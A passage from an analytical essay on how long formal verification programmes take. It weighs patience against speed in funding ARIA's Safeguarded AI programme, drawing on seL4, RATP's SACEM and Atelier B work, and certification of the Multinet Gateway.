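seL4 survived the loss of its main funder, but it already had users, a foundation and a university willing to step in at short notice. A new set of tools would have none of these unless somebody arranged them before its funding ended.

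### The case for patience

Proof tools improve over decades, as Atelier B did, but even successful ones can become very difficult to maintain. Bonvoisin reports that this happened to the programs RATP wrote to check the track data for SACEM and Line 14, and in 2009 RATP redesigned a newer tool to serve many lines.

Skills also take time to build up. According to Bonvoisin, people trained in formal methods were hard to find until the mid-2000s, more than 15 years after SACEM. Universities then began to teach the subject widely, and specialist companies appeared. He also says a steady flow of work makes RATP confident that it can keep the skills it needs. RATP was still starting new proof projects in 2016, 27 years after SACEM entered service.

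A team can break up much faster than it formed. After UNSW stepped in, InnovationAus reported that several core members of the seL4 team might still leave. Its article *China, Singapore line up for dumped CSIRO seL4 team* reports that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Singapore's state research agency had expressed interest in acquiring the team.

These examples favour patience partly because they come from projects that succeeded. A funder who had waited ten years for one of the failed kernel proofs would have less reason to recommend patience. RATP also had an unusual reason to wait, since it would run the trains for decades and benefit from every improvement.

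### The case for speed

AI could change radically during a programme as long as RATP's. seL4 took ten years to reach users. A method that was begun with Safeguarded AI and took as long would reach them in 2034. By then, companies might have used AI in power grids and hospitals for years without that method. Ammann writes that AI agents can already produce more software in an hour than human teams once wrote in months, so the amount of unverified code is also growing quickly.

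Long commitments can also tie up money in the wrong work. If ARIA had made its £18m machine-learning award when the programme began in 2024, the winner would probably have spent much of it by November 2025 on abilities that AI companies were about to provide anyway. ARIA saved most of the money because it waited and was then willing to cancel the award.

ARIA's next decision fits the argument for speed less well. It moved the £18m to tooling, which Ammann describes as making "long-horizon technical bets", but kept the end of 2027 as the deadline. Short cycles suit the parts of the programme that depend on what AI can do this year. A common mathematical language for power grids, clinical trials and software is much more like Atelier B. The programme ends 20 months after the new thesis, which is very little time to develop such a language and persuade people to use it.

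CSIRO's decision shows that a funder quick to drop failed projects also risks dropping a successful one because it looks finished.

The eight-week sprints in ARIA's cybersecurity call would have been far too short for seL4, whose engineers spent about 6.4 person-years on invariants alone. Sprints of that length look realistic now, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 in 102 days, which would fit into two sprints. However, they had an existing kernel to verify and a published description of the processor, and they did not prove confidentiality. They also had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents totalled about three times the length of their paper.

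The sprints also let a team find out early whether it can repair its proofs with little work, because the target changes every eight weeks. But they cannot test whether anyone will still be making those repairs in 2030.

### Which delays can money or AI shorten?

More money or better AI can speed up writing code, building tools, and searching for and repairing proofs. seL4 gives a rough idea of how much difference this would make. The helicopter flew 123 months after the main project began, and the kernel's first proof took 51 of those months. If the proof had taken 102 days, as it did for xv6, and nothing else had changed, the helicopter would have flown after about 75 months, which is 39% less time but still more than six years.

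That six-year period could also have been shorter, since it included further proofs and a wait for DARPA to start HACMS. Other delays depend on people outside the project.

Certification is the clearest case. Craigen and colleagues describe the Multinet Gateway, a device that Ford Aerospace built in the 1980s to keep data at different levels of secrecy apart on US military networks. Certification lasted from 1985 to 1988 and used about two-thirds of the $12m in contracts, while the formal methods took only nine person-years. The military used the device, but it still did not receive the top certificate, probably because officials did not regard it as a widely available commercial product.

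Faster proof would have done little about that, though AI might have helped with the first specifications, which the assessors found generally unreadable. Ford produced a much better version after a one-day meeting with the assessors.

Certifiers may also ask for more proof. On SACEM, the extra check they wanted delayed the line's new system by a year, according to *B*, a set of RATP slides (Pelhate, 2001). The check exposed real errors, so the delay was worthwhile, but a programme with a fixed end date might not have been able to wait.

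Adoption can be slow even when the customer is enthusiastic. In the late 2000s RATP began studying how to prove the safety of relay-based interlockings, the electrical systems that stop trains from taking conflicting routes. Bonvoisin expected the first new equipment to enter service at the end of 2016 with conventional validation, and the first version with formal proof only by 2019. That is about ten years, even though RATP already had expert staff, its own tools and its own railway.

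Agreeing on a specification can take a long time for similar reasons. A power grid's operator, its regulator and the public may disagree about how much risk of a blackout is acceptable, and a faster prover will not resolve that disagreement. ARIA's research on how to make such choices could help if somebody with the authority to decide uses it.

### What happens after 2027?

Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends, and lists how to bring this about as an open question. The tools will need maintenance, documentation, standards, some form of governance and a community of contributors, and her thesis sets out no budget or organisation for any of this.

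ARIA's tools will be open source or permissively licensed by default, so others will be free to continue the work. But open-source licensing did not protect seL4's funding. CSIRO's chief executive told the Australian parliament that because the technology was mature and open source, it was hard to see how Australia could build an industry on it.

Keeping a group of 20 people together, about the size of seL4's in 2021, would cost £2m to £5m a year at £100,000 to £250,000 per person-year. Over five years, that is £10m to £25m, or 17% to 42% of Safeguarded AI's budget. A smaller group could probably keep the tools working if AI does most of the repairs, but it would have little time for new research.

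If ARIA holds another applications call in 2027, the winners will have less than a year to finish unless it extends the programme.

Ammann names no buyer or regulator that has committed to using the results. She hopes that commercial products and partnerships with particular industries will lead to their use. RATP, by contrast, was paying for Atelier B while planning the line that would use it, and could require its supplier to adopt the method.
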